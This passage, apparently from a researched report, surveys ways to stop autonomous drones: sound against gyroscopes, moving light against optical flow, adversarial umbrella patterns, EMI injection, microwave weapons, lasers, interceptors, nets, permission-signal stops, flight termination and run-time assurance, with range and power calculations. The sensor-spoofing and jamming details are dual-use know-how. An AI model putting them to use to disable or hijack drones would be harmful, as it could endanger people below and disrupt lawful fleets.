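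The standard demonstration is *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015). Son, Shin and colleagues played tones to 15 types of gyroscope from a loudspeaker 10 centimetres away. Seven types resonated, some at audible frequencies and others at ultrasonic ones. The researchers then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and attached a small speaker to each, also 10 centimetres from the gyroscope.

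One drone fell in all 20 trials. Its flight software responded to the false readings by correcting for rotations that were not happening, so its rotor commands swung between their minimum and maximum. The other drone was unaffected. Its gyroscope resonated only on the axis that measures left and right turns, and a magnetometer also measured its heading.

The drone fell in all 20 trials, which at the 95% confidence level is compatible with the attack failing up to about 14% of the time. That figure applies only to this one drone with a speaker mounted on it. The drone was only about a metre off the ground, so the trials do not show how far a higher one might travel before it crashed. In the logged flight, the drone climbed normally again once the sound stopped.

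Distance is the main limit on this use of sound. Son and colleagues found that their drone crashed when the sound at the gyroscope reached about 108.5 decibels. In open air, sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance, so the level drops by 20 × log₁₀(d) decibels between one metre and d metres. The small speaker could therefore reach only about 17 centimetres. A specialised device producing 140 decibels at one metre would exceed the crash threshold by 31.5 decibels at that distance, giving it a range of 10^(31.5/20), or about 38 metres.

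Nobody tested the attack at 38 metres. The calculation leaves out sound absorbed by the air, any shielding around the chip and the difficulty of aiming at a moving drone. It also assumes that the loudspeaker's operator already knows the right pitch. A defender facing an unfamiliar drone could sweep through many pitches, but would then play the right one only part of the time. Equipment this loud could also damage the hearing of anyone nearby.

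Simple shielding may be enough to defeat the attack. Placing materials such as foam or an aluminium plate between the speaker and the gyroscope reduced the disturbance to about 24% and 16% of its original size on the two axes that measure tilt. In the researchers' simulation, the disturbance had to be at least 37% of its recorded size to swing the rotor commands all the way between their limits. Software may also help. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a later study from the same Korean university, KAIST, describes an attempt to recover the correct sensor values during an acoustic attack.

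Drones with learned controllers still depend on gyroscopes. Swift uses them to estimate its motion, and Betaflight uses them to balance the drone. The Delft drone combines gyroscope and camera data before the network calculates its motor commands. Neither team reports an acoustic test, but false accelerometer readings caused the Delft drone to crash several times. Hard turns and vibration had pushed the sensor past its limit of 16 times gravity, which threw off the position estimate.

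The team fixed this by calculating the acceleration that the drone's motors and drag should produce. If the measured acceleration differed from the calculated value by more than 22 metres per second squared, the software used the calculated value. With this correction, the network that won the time trial completed all three of its remaining flights, compared with two of four without it. These are too few flights to establish reliability, but they show that a drone can sometimes fly through a sensor failure that would previously have brought it down.

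### Moving light under the drone

Optical flow software treats the ground as stationary, according to course slides from the University of Padua. If the image moves, the software registers this as drift and steers the drone to cancel it. A moving pattern of light on the ground can produce the same image as real drift and trigger the same correction.

A common method of measuring this motion, called Lucas–Kanade, assumes that a point keeps its brightness as it moves across the image. For each pixel this gives the equation

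I_x·u + I_y·v + I_t = 0

where u and v are the horizontal and vertical motion, I_x and I_y describe how brightness changes across the image, and I_t describes how it changes over time. One pixel cannot determine two unknowns, so the software combines the equations from a small patch. Nothing in them distinguishes paint on the ground from light falling on it.

If the pattern fills the camera's view, the drone keeps correcting until it matches the pattern's velocity, because the image is then still. A pattern moving east at one metre per second would therefore make the drone drift east at the same speed. If the software averages all the points it tracks and only half of them lie on the pattern, the drone would drift at about half that speed.

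*Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (Davidson, Wu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this kind of attack on two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and the APM 2.5 ArduCopter. It also proposed a defence based on RANSAC, an algorithm that looks for the motion that most of the tracked points agree on and discards the points that don't fit. A pattern that supplies only a minority of the points then has little effect.

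The pattern must be larger the higher the drone flies, which limits the attack to low heights. To cover half of a square view from the 60-degree camera in the earlier example, a projector would have to light about 67 square metres with the drone at 10 metres and almost 1,700 at 50 metres. A smaller pattern may be enough over plain concrete, where it could provide most of the points worth tracking. In daylight, the pattern would also have to be bright enough to show up in sunlight.

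A satellite fix can reveal the false movement because it shows the drone leaving its position. The racing drones have a similar check, since they use their cameras to measure their position from gates whose locations are already in the software. A moving light that disturbed Swift's odometry would add an error, but seeing the next gate would help correct it.

### An umbrella that changes the apparent distance

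Some consumer and police drones can follow a person at a set distance. Their software draws a box around the person in each image and judges the distance partly by the size of the box. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on this step that uses a patterned umbrella. The pattern makes the tracking network draw the box too small, so the software calculates that the person is further away than they are and brings the drone closer.

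Suppose the drone is set to follow at distance D, and the pattern shrinks the box to a fraction k of its proper size. An object's size in an image is inversely proportional to its distance, so the box returns to the proper size for distance D when the drone is at distance kD. To bring a drone set to follow at 5 metres within half a metre, the pattern would have to shrink the box to one-tenth of its proper size.

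Xie (2026) reports in *FlyTrap*, a summary of the work for a security conference, a 100% success rate at pulling drones within half a metre in closed-loop experiments, where each movement of the drone changed what its camera saw next. The attack also worked on three commercial models, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, but the summary gives no separate success rate for them. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) describes about a year of experiments in various outdoor environments.

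Those results show that the umbrella attack depends less on one model than the loudspeaker attack did. But it works only on a drone that keeps its distance from its target, so it would do little against an attack drone meant to hit the object it is tracking. It also wouldn't affect a drone on a fixed route or a racing drone looking for gates.

Once the drone has been pulled closer, someone still has to catch it, cause a collision or disturb its sensors from close range, which Xie and colleagues list as possible aims. UC Irvine, where the team works, cites the misuse of tracking drones by stalkers. An umbrella that brings the drone within reach could help a person being followed, but it would be no use to a guard who needs to keep a drone away from a building.

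### Crashes and diversions instead of a stop

| Method | Range | Dependence on the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound against the gyroscope | 10 cm in the tests by Son and colleagues, about 38 m by calculation | High: one of two drones fell | Crash |
| Moving light against optical flow | Low flight only, because the pattern must fill much of the view | Works only if the drone relies on optical flow and lacks a good check | Diversion |
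| Patterned umbrella against target following | Within the drone's following distance | Worked on three commercial models, but only affects drones that keep a set distance | Diversion towards the umbrella, possibly followed by capture or a crash |

Unlike jamming, these methods can work on a drone that needs no radio and whose maker has set no failsafe for a lost link, so in that respect they are closer to an off-switch. But each depends on a particular sensor and on how the software uses it. The loudspeaker, for example, was useless against a different gyroscope. As with jamming, anyone with the right equipment can use these methods.

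False sensor data could in principle bring a drone to an orderly stop if it triggers a safe response. For example, a drone with obstacle avoidance might brake if false camera data showed a wall ahead. The stop would depend on the drone's programming, much as a jammed consumer drone lands because of its settings, and a drone programmed differently could turn away and continue.

Stronger interference with a sensor can make a safe stop less likely. PX4, ArduPilot and the racing drones all need gyroscope readings to stay level, including during a landing. If sound has overwhelmed the gyroscope, the drone may still receive an order to land but can no longer carry it out.

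## Microwaves, lasers, interceptors and nets

A drone that can fly without a radio signal still needs working circuits, rotors and an airframe, which a defender can attack directly. High-power microwave weapons overload the circuits. Lasers burn through part of the aircraft, while interceptor drones, guns and nets hit it or tangle its rotors. None of these methods depends on triggering a failsafe, and most require less knowledge of the drone's sensors than attacks that target those sensors with sound or light.

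### How microwaves differ from jamming

Jamming signals enter a drone through an antenna and leave the receiver unharmed. A microwave weapon transmits enough energy to induce voltages in the drone's other circuits too. The energy enters through antennas, wiring, sensors and gaps in the casing, according to *Nowa broń dosłownie usmaży drony. Testują mikrofalową tarczę* (Spider's Web, 2026). It can damage the flight controller, the power regulators and the electronics that drive the motors.

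Any wire or metal track on a circuit board acts to some extent as an antenna. A passing radio wave pushes the electrons in it back and forth, which adds an unwanted voltage to the one already there. Digital circuits read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. A weak unwanted voltage leaves the digits unchanged, a stronger one changes some of them, and a very strong one destroys components.

If the digits change, the flight computer may act on false data, freeze or restart. Engineers call this upset, as opposed to damage. A quadcopter can fall in either case, because its balance loop must run many times a second. After an upset, it might recover if the disturbance ends while the drone is still high enough.

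Microwave energy can still enter a drone that has no command link or satellite receiver, through the wires that connect its camera, computer and motors. A learned controller runs on the same kinds of chips as other software and cannot fly the drone if they fail.

### A laboratory attack on the sensor wiring

Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) studied this effect at KAIST, the Korean university behind the loudspeaker experiment. In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, they aimed radio waves at the connection that carries readings from the motion sensors to the flight computer. Sound has to match a particular gyroscope, but disturbing this connection can corrupt every reading at once because all the motion sensors use it.

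Researchers first blocked and disturbed the signals on the wires to see what the flight computer received. They then transmitted radio waves at the circuit while covering one part at a time with aluminium foil, and found that the flight computer's board was acting as the antenna. Each type of board was most vulnerable at a particular frequency, whichever sensor they attached to it. The power needed depended on both the board and the sensor.

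As in the loudspeaker attack, false readings make the balance loop tip the drone over. Jang and colleagues tested this on hovering drones in a shielded chamber, using a directional antenna and up to 100 watts. They report that the drones crashed instantly when attacked from several metres away. The power needed at each distance matched their theoretical estimate. They also showed that the method can disturb camera image sensors, which a drone needs to navigate by camera.

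The method's main drawback for a defender is that the right frequency depends on the drone model. Jang and colleagues assume that whoever is attacking the drone can identify it and has already found the frequency by testing another of the same model. A defender may not have that information about a home-built drone, or about a military one whose maker has just changed its circuit board.

The team also tried the attack on DJI drones and on drones with Pixhawk flight controllers, which are common open-source hardware. Their web page *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones* explains why they could not run a proper flight test. Radio regulations required a shielded chamber, which also blocked GPS, and the Pixhawk drone could not hover without GPS. The DJI drone needed at least 15 metres of height to hover without GPS, and it swung like a pendulum when the researchers tied it to a weight.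 The chamber tests therefore could not show what the attack would do to a DJI drone in normal flight.

### Why the range is short

The power per square metre in a radio beam is P·G/(4πd²), as it is for a jammer. Jammers reach further than microwave weapons because they need far less power at the drone. The 10-watt jammer in the earlier example delivers about 3 millionths of a watt per square metre at 500 metres, which is enough to overwhelm the signal from a handheld controller 2 kilometres away. A 100-watt transmitter without a directional antenna delivers about 0.3 watts per square metre at 5 metres, or 100,000 times as much.

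If the KAIST attack worked with 100 watts at 5 metres, the same effect at 1 kilometre would take 40,000 times the power, because the power needed rises with the square of the distance. That is 4 megawatts with the same antenna, or 40 kilowatts with one that concentrates the beam 100 times more.

A weapon that does not match its frequency to the drone needs even more power. Jang and colleagues put the power needed to burn out circuits at hundreds of megawatts or more. Spider's Web reports power on the order of gigawatts for Alecto, a pickup-mounted weapon from the American company ThinKom. A pickup can supply this much power because the pulses are very short. A one-gigawatt pulse lasting 100 nanoseconds would carry 100 joules, about as much energy as a 10-watt light bulb uses in ten seconds.

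Published ranges for microwave weapons are mostly between 1 and 3 kilometres. Army Technology gives 1 kilometre for a British weapon. India's defence research organisation claims up to 1 kilometre against small commercial quadcopters, according to Indian Defense News' *DRDO's Microwave Weapon Targets Drone Swarms At One-Kilometre Range, Eyes Five-Kilometre Extension* (2026). The Chinese manufacturer Norinco claims more than 3 kilometres for its Hurricane 3000, and BGR's *China Is Coming For Drones Like A Hurricane With This Microwave Weapon* puts the American Leonidas at about 2 kilometres. These figures mean little unless the type of drone and the effect on it are known, since a sturdier drone would have to be closer for the weapon to have the same effect.

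The square law also helps in judging promised improvements. India's goal of reaching 5 kilometres by the end of 2026 would require 25 times the power, a much narrower beam, or both. Microwave Journal reports that Epirus, the maker of Leonidas, expected its second generation to have 30% more power and more than twice the range. The extra power alone would increase the range by only 14%, so the rest would have to come from a narrower beam or from pulses that disturb circuits more effectively at the same power.

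### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*UK radio frequency directed energy weapon downs first UAV swarm in test* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that the British government announced its results on 17 April 2025. Two of the results for Leonidas come from press releases by its maker (Epirus, 2025, 2026). The most recent comes from a US Army prototype built around the same system and described in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026).

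| Test | Drones | Result | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Wales, announced April 2025 | More than 100 across all trials | Two swarms brought down in one engagement | UK Ministry of Defence |
| Camp Atterbury, Indiana, 26 August 2025 | 61, including 49 at once | All 61 disabled | Epirus, with military observers present |
| US government site, December 2025 | One, controlled through a fibre-optic cable | Disabled | Epirus, with video |
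| White Sands, New Mexico, June 2026 | 12 | All 12 fell | Scoles, on a demonstration for the US defence secretary |

Sources differ on the British figure. Army Technology describes a swarm of up to 100 drones, but *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, from the ministry's procurement arm, Defence Equipment & Support, gives "more than 100" as the total for all the trials. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. According to Unmanned Airspace's *British soldiers take down drone swarm with radio wave weapon*, the weapon can either disrupt or damage a drone's components, so some of the drones may have suffered no permanent harm.

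Epirus's 61 out of 61 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single pulse accounted for 49 of the drones and the company's description implies about seven separate engagements. Seven successes in seven are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 35%. Officials from nine allied countries attended, and Unmanned Airspace reports that Axios said it was the only news outlet invited. These witnesses could confirm that the drones fell, but Epirus had arranged the event for an audience, and its press release does not give the distances.

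Another scenario tested control of the beam. Two drones flew close together, an audience member chose one, and only that one fell. A jammer covering both drones' frequencies could not normally affect just one of them. If the result holds outside a demonstration, a microwave weapon could do less harm to nearby equipment than wide-area jamming, although anything else in the beam would be at risk.

The fibre-optic test is the most useful of the four for judging what would stop an autonomous drone. If a radio-controlled drone falls, the weapon may only have broken its link and triggered a failsafe. This drone received its commands through a cable, so that explanation does not apply. According to Focus' *Армія США показала мікрохвильову гармату ThinKom проти дронів*, the video shows it falling after one or two seconds, and each shot shows only one drone.

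Epirus does not say in either press release that any of its targets navigated by camera or flew under a learned controller. Such a drone would probably be vulnerable too, because its sensors, computer and motors also depend on wiring. But the power needed could differ, since the KAIST experiments showed large differences between circuit boards.

There is less public evidence for other weapons. Focus found no footage showing the results of the Army's test of Alecto. The Army was also testing its own demonstrator, Honey Badger, in June 2026, according to *US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says* (Rozouvan, 2026).

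The Army appears somewhat cautious about buying Leonidas. It ordered four prototypes for $66.1 million, or about $16.5 million each, and later bought two more. Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Indirect Fire Protection Capability System* (2026) reports that the Army has no plans to buy others. But on 5 October 2026 the Pentagon chose Leonidas and three lasers for a trial at American bases, according to *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026). Soldiers will run and maintain the weapons themselves for a year.

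Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the task force running the trial, said that "the science works" but that the military still had to learn how to use the weapons in practice. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push* (2026) reports that he wants data on power, repairs and cost so that the armed services can compare the weapons with interceptors. The trial could provide much better evidence than the demonstrations, because it will also record breakdowns.

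### Lasers

A laser stops a drone by heating one spot until a part such as a motor, battery or wing fails. The heating doesn't depend on the drone's software or radio, but the beam has to stay on the target. The weapons at the White Sands demonstration ranged from 20 to 300 kilowatts, according to Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth*.

A drone crossing at 25 metres per second a kilometre away moves about 1.4 degrees each second. To stay within 5 centimetres of one spot on the drone, a laser has to follow that movement to within 0.003 degrees. The radar that ThinKom uses with Alecto tracks to within 0.5 degrees, or about 9 metres at that distance. That may be enough for a wide microwave beam, but a laser needs a camera to refine its aim.

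A laser also needs a clear line of sight, so it cannot hit a drone flying behind a row of buildings. Aftergood (2018) quotes a Congressional Research Service report that lists weakening of the beam, limited range and the inability to hit targets out of sight as basic limits of directed-energy weapons. Fog and smoke scatter laser light, so the beam has to stay on the target longer or cannot reach it at all. Microwaves pass through fog and smoke more easily, but buildings and hills can block them too.

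The electricity for each laser shot is cheap. A 20-kilowatt beam held on a drone for five seconds delivers 100 kilojoules. If the laser turns 30% of its electricity into light, the shot uses about 0.09 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few cents.

Lasers have seen more operational use than microwave weapons. On 25 August 2026 soldiers at the US southern border used a laser to stop three drones that officials believed were linked to drug cartels, according to *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026). This is an official account of a success and doesn't provide a measured hit rate. Independent testing has been harder to find. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote in *Directed Energy Maneuver-Short Range Air Defense (DE M-SHORAD)* (2024) that data from a three-day assessment of a vehicle-mounted laser would not be adequate for even an early judgement.

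Two earlier incidents at the border show the danger of firing at the wrong target. In February 2026, according to Scoles, the US border agency fired a laser at what may have been a party balloon. The aviation regulator, which had not been told in advance, closed the airspace around El Paso airport. Two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down one of the border agency's drones. A laser can destroy an object that its operators have misidentified. Jamming would not have affected a balloon, though it could still have disrupted other equipment.

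### How many drones one laser can stop

A group of drones approaching from 2 kilometres away at 25 metres per second arrives in 80 seconds. A laser that needs 5 seconds for each drone can stop 16 of them, so if 20 attack together, four get through. In general, a laser can stop R/(v·t) drones, where R is the distance over which it can fire, v is the drones' speed and t is the time it needs for each one.

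This assumes that the laser moves to the next drone instantly, never misses and can keep firing until the last drone arrives. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Firing time | Drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 seconds | 16 |
| The laser takes 2 seconds to move between targets | 80 seconds | 11 |
| The drones must fall at least 500 metres away | 60 seconds | 12 |
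| The drones fly at 50 metres per second | 40 seconds | 8 |
| Haze doubles the time needed for each drone | 80 seconds | 8 |

With the first three changes combined, the laser stops only four drones. A second laser would double that number if the two never fired at the same drone.

An attacker has to send the drones close together to get this advantage. If thirty drones arrived ten seconds apart, the attack would last about five minutes, and one laser could stop them all if its power supply and cooling held out. Autonomous drones can time their arrival without a radio link, for example by following stored schedules, so jamming would not necessarily prevent them from arriving together.

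A microwave weapon has less time but can stop several drones with each pulse. If its range is 1 kilometre, the same drones reach it 40 seconds after coming within range. At that distance, a beam 10 degrees wide is about 175 metres across, enough to cover a tight swarm. The attacker can send drones from several directions, which forces the operators to turn the beam.

The two weapons can also work in sequence. If 30 drones attack together, the laser could stop eight between 2 kilometres and 1 kilometre, and the microwave weapon would face the other 22. Defense and Munitions quotes Epirus's chief executive describing his product as a "final protective fires solution" within a layered defence. Its short range suits that role but leaves little time to respond if the weapon fails.

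Detection range limits the time further. The radar paired with Alecto detects drones at 2.7 to 11.4 kilometres, depending on their size. If it detects a small drone at 2.7 kilometres, the crew has 28 seconds before the drone reaches 2 kilometres. If they take longer than that to decide whether it is hostile, they lose part of their firing time.

### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone flies to its target and rams it, explodes beside it or catches it in a net. It can reach much further than a laser and fly around obstacles, but the defender usually needs at least one interceptor for each attacking drone.

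An interceptor's speed matters most when it has to chase its target. Suppose an interceptor flies at 300 kilometres an hour and starts 2 kilometres behind a Geran-2 flying at 240. It takes two minutes to catch up, and the Geran-2 covers another 8 kilometres in that time. If they approach head-on from the same distance, they meet in 13 seconds. A jet-powered Geran-3 has a top speed of 480 kilometres an hour, and at that speed the same interceptor could not catch it from behind. The interceptor would have to start ahead of the jet and would probably get only one attempt.

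The lower share of jet-powered Shaheds stopped in Ukraine in late November 2026 fits this pattern, but the counts include drones stopped by other means, so they don't show how often interceptors alone succeed.

American evidence is no more precise. In April 2026 the missile-defence analyst Tom Karako told DefenseScoop (2026) that two interceptor systems, Coyote and Merops, had "probably" accounted for most of the defence against drones in the Middle East, though he called this a suspicion. US Central Command gave no figure when DefenseScoop asked how many Iranian drones the military had shot down.

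Jamming can interfere with a defender's own interceptors. An operator may need a radio link to guide the interceptor or approve the attack, and the Blaze interceptor destroys itself if its link breaks. A base that jams every drone band could therefore stop its own interceptors without stopping an autonomous attacker. The defender has to leave some frequencies unjammed or use interceptors that need no link after launch.

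One version of Coyote carries a microwave weapon instead of an explosive charge, according to Laser Wars. Flying the transmitter close to the target compensates for the weapon's short range. The same transmitter and antenna deliver 10,000 times as much power per square metre at 10 metres as at 1 kilometre. A small aircraft can carry only a limited power supply and antenna, but it needs far less power at close range.

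Interceptors cost more per shot than lasers but less to acquire. Suppose an interceptor costs $5,000 and succeeds half the time, so each drone stopped costs $10,000. A $6 million laser would have to stop 600 drones to bring its purchase price per drone down to that level, not counting crew or repairs. Scanlon reports that Ross used the example of a $6 million system when he told reporters he was sceptical of cost per shot alone. By this comparison, a laser is better value at a base under constant attack, and interceptors are better value at one attacked by a few drones a year.

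A Pentagon official quoted by Lopez contrasted cheap laser shots with firing a $2 million missile at an inexpensive drone. At that price, three missiles would cost as much as the laser in the example.

### Guns, nets and falling debris

Guns are cheap and respond almost at once, but a small drone is hard to hit. A bullet averaging 800 metres per second takes 1.25 seconds to travel a kilometre, while a drone at 25 metres per second moves about 31 metres. At 200 metres, the bullet takes a quarter of a second and the drone moves about 6 metres, so the gunner has a much better chance of hitting it, but the drone is only eight seconds away. In slides comparing ways to stop drones, Jang and colleagues list accuracy and collateral damage as the weaknesses of machine guns.

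A net stops a drone by tangling its rotors. A gun or another drone can fire or carry the net, but only over a short distance, and must then reload. Jang and colleagues put the response time for nets and colliding drones at under ten seconds. At ten seconds per drone, one launcher could attempt at most eight captures in the 80-second example. In practice it would attempt fewer, because the drones would be out of range for most of that time.

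A net hung over an entrance or a parked vehicle needs no aiming or advance warning, but it covers only a small area. A drone's warhead may still explode when the drone hits the net, so the net has to hang far enough away from whatever it protects.

All these methods can leave a drone, or parts of one, falling. If a drone loses power 100 metres above the ground while flying at 25 metres per second, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands roughly 110 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. Disabling it 100 metres before a building may therefore cause it to hit the building. Winged drones can glide much further.

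Epirus says its operators can choose where a drone comes down because its microwaves take effect almost immediately, and at Camp Atterbury they dropped one inside a marked safe zone. To do this, they must know the drone's height and speed and have open ground in the right place. A laser gives less control over the landing point because the beam may take several seconds to burn through. As Scanlon notes, lasers and microwaves leave no unexploded ammunition of their own, but the drone's warhead may still be live when it reaches the ground.

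A net with a parachute gives the most control over a single light drone because it brings it down slowly and mostly intact, with its flight log still readable.

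## Stops built into the aircraft, and the rules that ask for them

A defender using microwaves, lasers or nets has to find the drone and hit it in time. The drone's maker or owner can instead build in a way to stop it. This does not help against an intruder whose drone lacks this feature, but it is the most direct way to shut off a learned controller.

### Stopping on command and stopping on silence

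A drone built to stop on command keeps flying if jamming blocks the command. In this design, which is the obvious one, the drone checks a digital signature on the order so that only an authorized sender can stop it.

In the opposite design, a transmitter sends the drone a signed permission at regular intervals, and the drone stops when it no longer receives them. The owner can stop the drone by switching off the transmitter. Jamming can't prevent this, because blocking the permissions also stops the drone. Railways use the same idea in the dead man's handle, which brakes a train when the driver lets go.

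Each permission also needs a number that the drone has not received before. Otherwise someone could record a genuine permission and replay it to keep the drone flying after its owner has switched off the transmitter.

| What happens | Drone that stops on command | Drone that stops on silence |
|---|---|---|
| The owner wants it to stop and the link is clear | Stops at once | Stops after a short wait |
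| The owner wants it to stop and someone is jamming | Keeps flying | Stops after a short wait |
| The owner wants it to fly and someone is jamming | Keeps flying | Stops after a short wait |
| The owner's transmitter breaks down | Keeps flying | Stops after a short wait |

An ordinary link-loss failsafe also triggers when a signal is lost, but the pilot is already using that signal to fly the drone. When a drone can fly without a link, the permission signal's only purpose is to provide a way to stop it.

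### How often a healthy drone stops by mistake

Suppose the transmitter sends one permission a second, the link loses 10% of them at random, and the drone stops after five misses in a row. A false stop happens when one permission arrives and the next five are lost. The chance of this in any second is 0.9 × 0.1⁵, or 0.000009, which works out to about 0.03 false stops an hour, or one every 31 hours of flight. If jamming blocks every permission, the drone begins to stop within five seconds.

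One false stop in 31 hours may be tolerable for a single survey drone. At that rate, a company with 100 drones that each fly eight hours a day would have about 26 false stops a day.

Real losses also tend to cluster, because a building or hill can block the signal for several seconds at a time. Suppose the link still loses 10% of permissions overall, but after one loss the next permission has a 50% chance of being lost too. The drone would then stop by mistake about 11 times an hour, roughly 350 times as often as it would if losses were independent. The table shows how both rates change with the number of misses allowed.

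| Misses before a stop | False stops per hour, random losses | False stops per hour, clustered losses | Distance flown at 20 m/s before the stop begins, under full jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 45 | 60 m |
| 5 | 0.03 | 11 | 100 m |
| 8 | 0.00003 | 1.4 | 160 m |
| 14 | Practically none | 0.02 | 280 m |

When losses are clustered, the designer has to allow about 14 misses to match the false-stop rate that five misses gave with random losses. The designer therefore cannot choose the limit from the average loss rate alone, and needs recordings of how long the link drops out along the intended routes.

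Partial jamming affects this design more than it affects a normal command link. In the earlier example, the controller sent 50 messages a second, and a jammer that destroyed 80% of them took almost two hours on average to trigger a one-second failsafe. With one permission a second and a limit of five misses, the same loss rate stops the drone after about ten seconds. Sending permissions more often while keeping the five-second limit would make the drone less sensitive to partial jamming, and the owner could still stop it by switching off the transmitter.

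### Anyone with a jammer can ground the fleet

The drone's receiver cannot distinguish a permission signal that the owner has stopped sending from one that is being jammed. Anyone who jams the signal can therefore stop every drone in range. According to Sharifi and colleagues, demonstrations show that even modest interference can make commercial multi-rotor drones lose their command link or enter a failsafe. If a delivery company's whole fleet stops when the signal is lost, one person with a jammer can halt deliveries across a neighbourhood and make drones land in streets and gardens.

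Designers can make the permission harder to block by sending it over several links, such as a direct radio link and a mobile network, so that an attacker has to block all of them at once. Sharifi and colleagues rate redundant links and relays as effective for drones that fly as a fleet. Extra links help less against a hill or tall building, which may block several of them together.

Longer permissions also help, because if each one is valid for ten minutes, a short burst of jamming won't stop the drone. But if a fault develops during jamming, the owner may have to wait ten minutes for the drone to stop, and at 20 metres per second it could fly 12 kilometres in that time. A sensible compromise is to combine a signed stop command, which works at once when the link is clear, with a silence limit as a backup. The owner still has to choose how much unwanted flight to accept in return for fewer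 unwanted stops.

A public authority could in principle send the permissions, and withdraw them over a football match or a motorcade. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, point out that makers typically load permanent no-fly zones onto drones in advance, but that authorities have few ways to enforce temporary ones on a drone that doesn't comply, partly because drones lack the supporting hardware and software. A permission receiver would fill part of that gap for drones sold in shops, but someone building a drone at home could leave it out.

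### Flight termination systems

A flight termination system is separate from the autopilot's computer, so it can end the flight whatever the autopilot is doing, even if that computer has failed. On a multi-rotor drone it usually cuts power to the motors and may open a parachute. On a winged drone it may also move the control surfaces so that the aircraft spirals down instead of gliding away. Rocket launch sites have used such systems for decades to destroy rockets that leave their planned path.

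The termination system needs its own receiver, battery and wiring. Suppose an autopilot fault sends a drone off course once in 1,000 flight hours, and the termination system fails one time in 100 when needed. If the two failures are independent, a drone goes off course and can't be stopped once in 100,000 flight hours. If one autopilot fault in ten also disables the termination system, because the two systems share a battery or a processor, this happens about once in 9,000 hours.

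PX4's kill switch lacks this independence, because the autopilot has to carry out the command and may ignore it if it has frozen.

A termination system with its own radio can still be vulnerable to jamming if it acts only on command. It also needs to act when its own permission signal stops or when the drone crosses a boundary.

European rules for riskier flights use this kind of boundary. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation regulators, wrote SORA, a method for assessing such flights, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it. The operator defines the airspace where the drone may fly and a surrounding buffer of ground where it may come down. Keeping the drone inside these limits is called containment.

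Where the surrounding area calls for stricter containment, version 2.0 of SORA, from 2019, sets a limit of one departure from the permitted volume per 10,000 flight hours. It also requires that no single failure of the drone or an outside system supporting it can take the drone beyond the buffer. With the invented figures above, a drone whose termination system shared parts with the autopilot would slightly exceed the limit on departures. It would also fail the single-failure requirement if one fault could both send the drone away and prevent the termination system from stopping it.

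Satellite navigation counts as an outside system for this purpose. A virtual fence that relies on satellite position alone therefore has to end the flight when the position disappears, or the drone could cross the fence without triggering it. Jamming would then bring the drone down inside its buffer. Spoofing is harder to guard against, because a false position inside the fence looks like a normal flight.

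A drone needs room to stop. At 20 metres per second, a drone with a five-second silence limit flies 100 metres before its motors cut out, and that distance must fit inside the permitted volume. If the drone is 100 metres above the ground, it then falls for about 4.5 seconds and travels another 90 metres horizontally, ignoring air resistance. SORA's simplest rule requires a ground buffer at least as wide as the drone's height, so the drone would land just inside it. At 30 metres per second, the drone would travel 135 metres while falling and could land outside the buffer.

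### The American rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight

In the United States, Part 107, the ordinary rule for small commercial drones, requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. A company that wants to fly farther needs individual permission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a proposed replacement, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), Part 108 would end case-by-case permission and set standards for identifying drones by radio, avoiding other aircraft and certifying operators.

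The proposal was still not law in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House's regulatory review office had held the final version since 10 July, and that Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the published proposal was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

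According to the FAA's summary, the proposal would require operators to ensure adequate radio coverage and set out procedures for losing communications. But those procedures need not make the drone stop. A delivery company could reasonably argue that finishing the route is safer than landing at a random spot, and its drone would then fly on under jamming. If the final rule follows the proposal, a defender still couldn't assume that a legally operated delivery drone will land when jammed.

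### Simple code that can overrule a neural network

Triggering a flight termination system usually makes the aircraft fall, so it is a last resort. Run-time assurance is a less drastic design that monitors complex software and replaces its commands when the software is about to break a limit. ASTM International describes this design in its standard F3269.

The design has three main parts. The first is the complicated software, such as a neural network that nobody can test in every situation. The second is a monitor that checks a few measurable quantities, such as height, speed and distance from a boundary. The third is a much simpler recovery controller, which can only do something like brake, hover or land. If the monitor detects that a limit is close, a switch disconnects the complicated software from the motors and connects the recovery controller.

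The monitor has to act while the recovery controller can still succeed. Suppose a drone is flying towards a boundary at 20 metres per second, switching to the recovery controller takes 0.2 seconds, and that controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The drone travels 4 metres before it starts to brake and then 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, while braking. The monitor has to take over at least 44 metres before the boundary. Engineers can check this calculation without knowing how the network makes its decisions.

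This arrangement would give a drone like Swift, the racing drone from Zurich, the stop that its network lacks. The monitor could check the time since the last permission, along with speed and height. After five seconds without a new permission, it would switch to the recovery controller, and the network would not need retraining.

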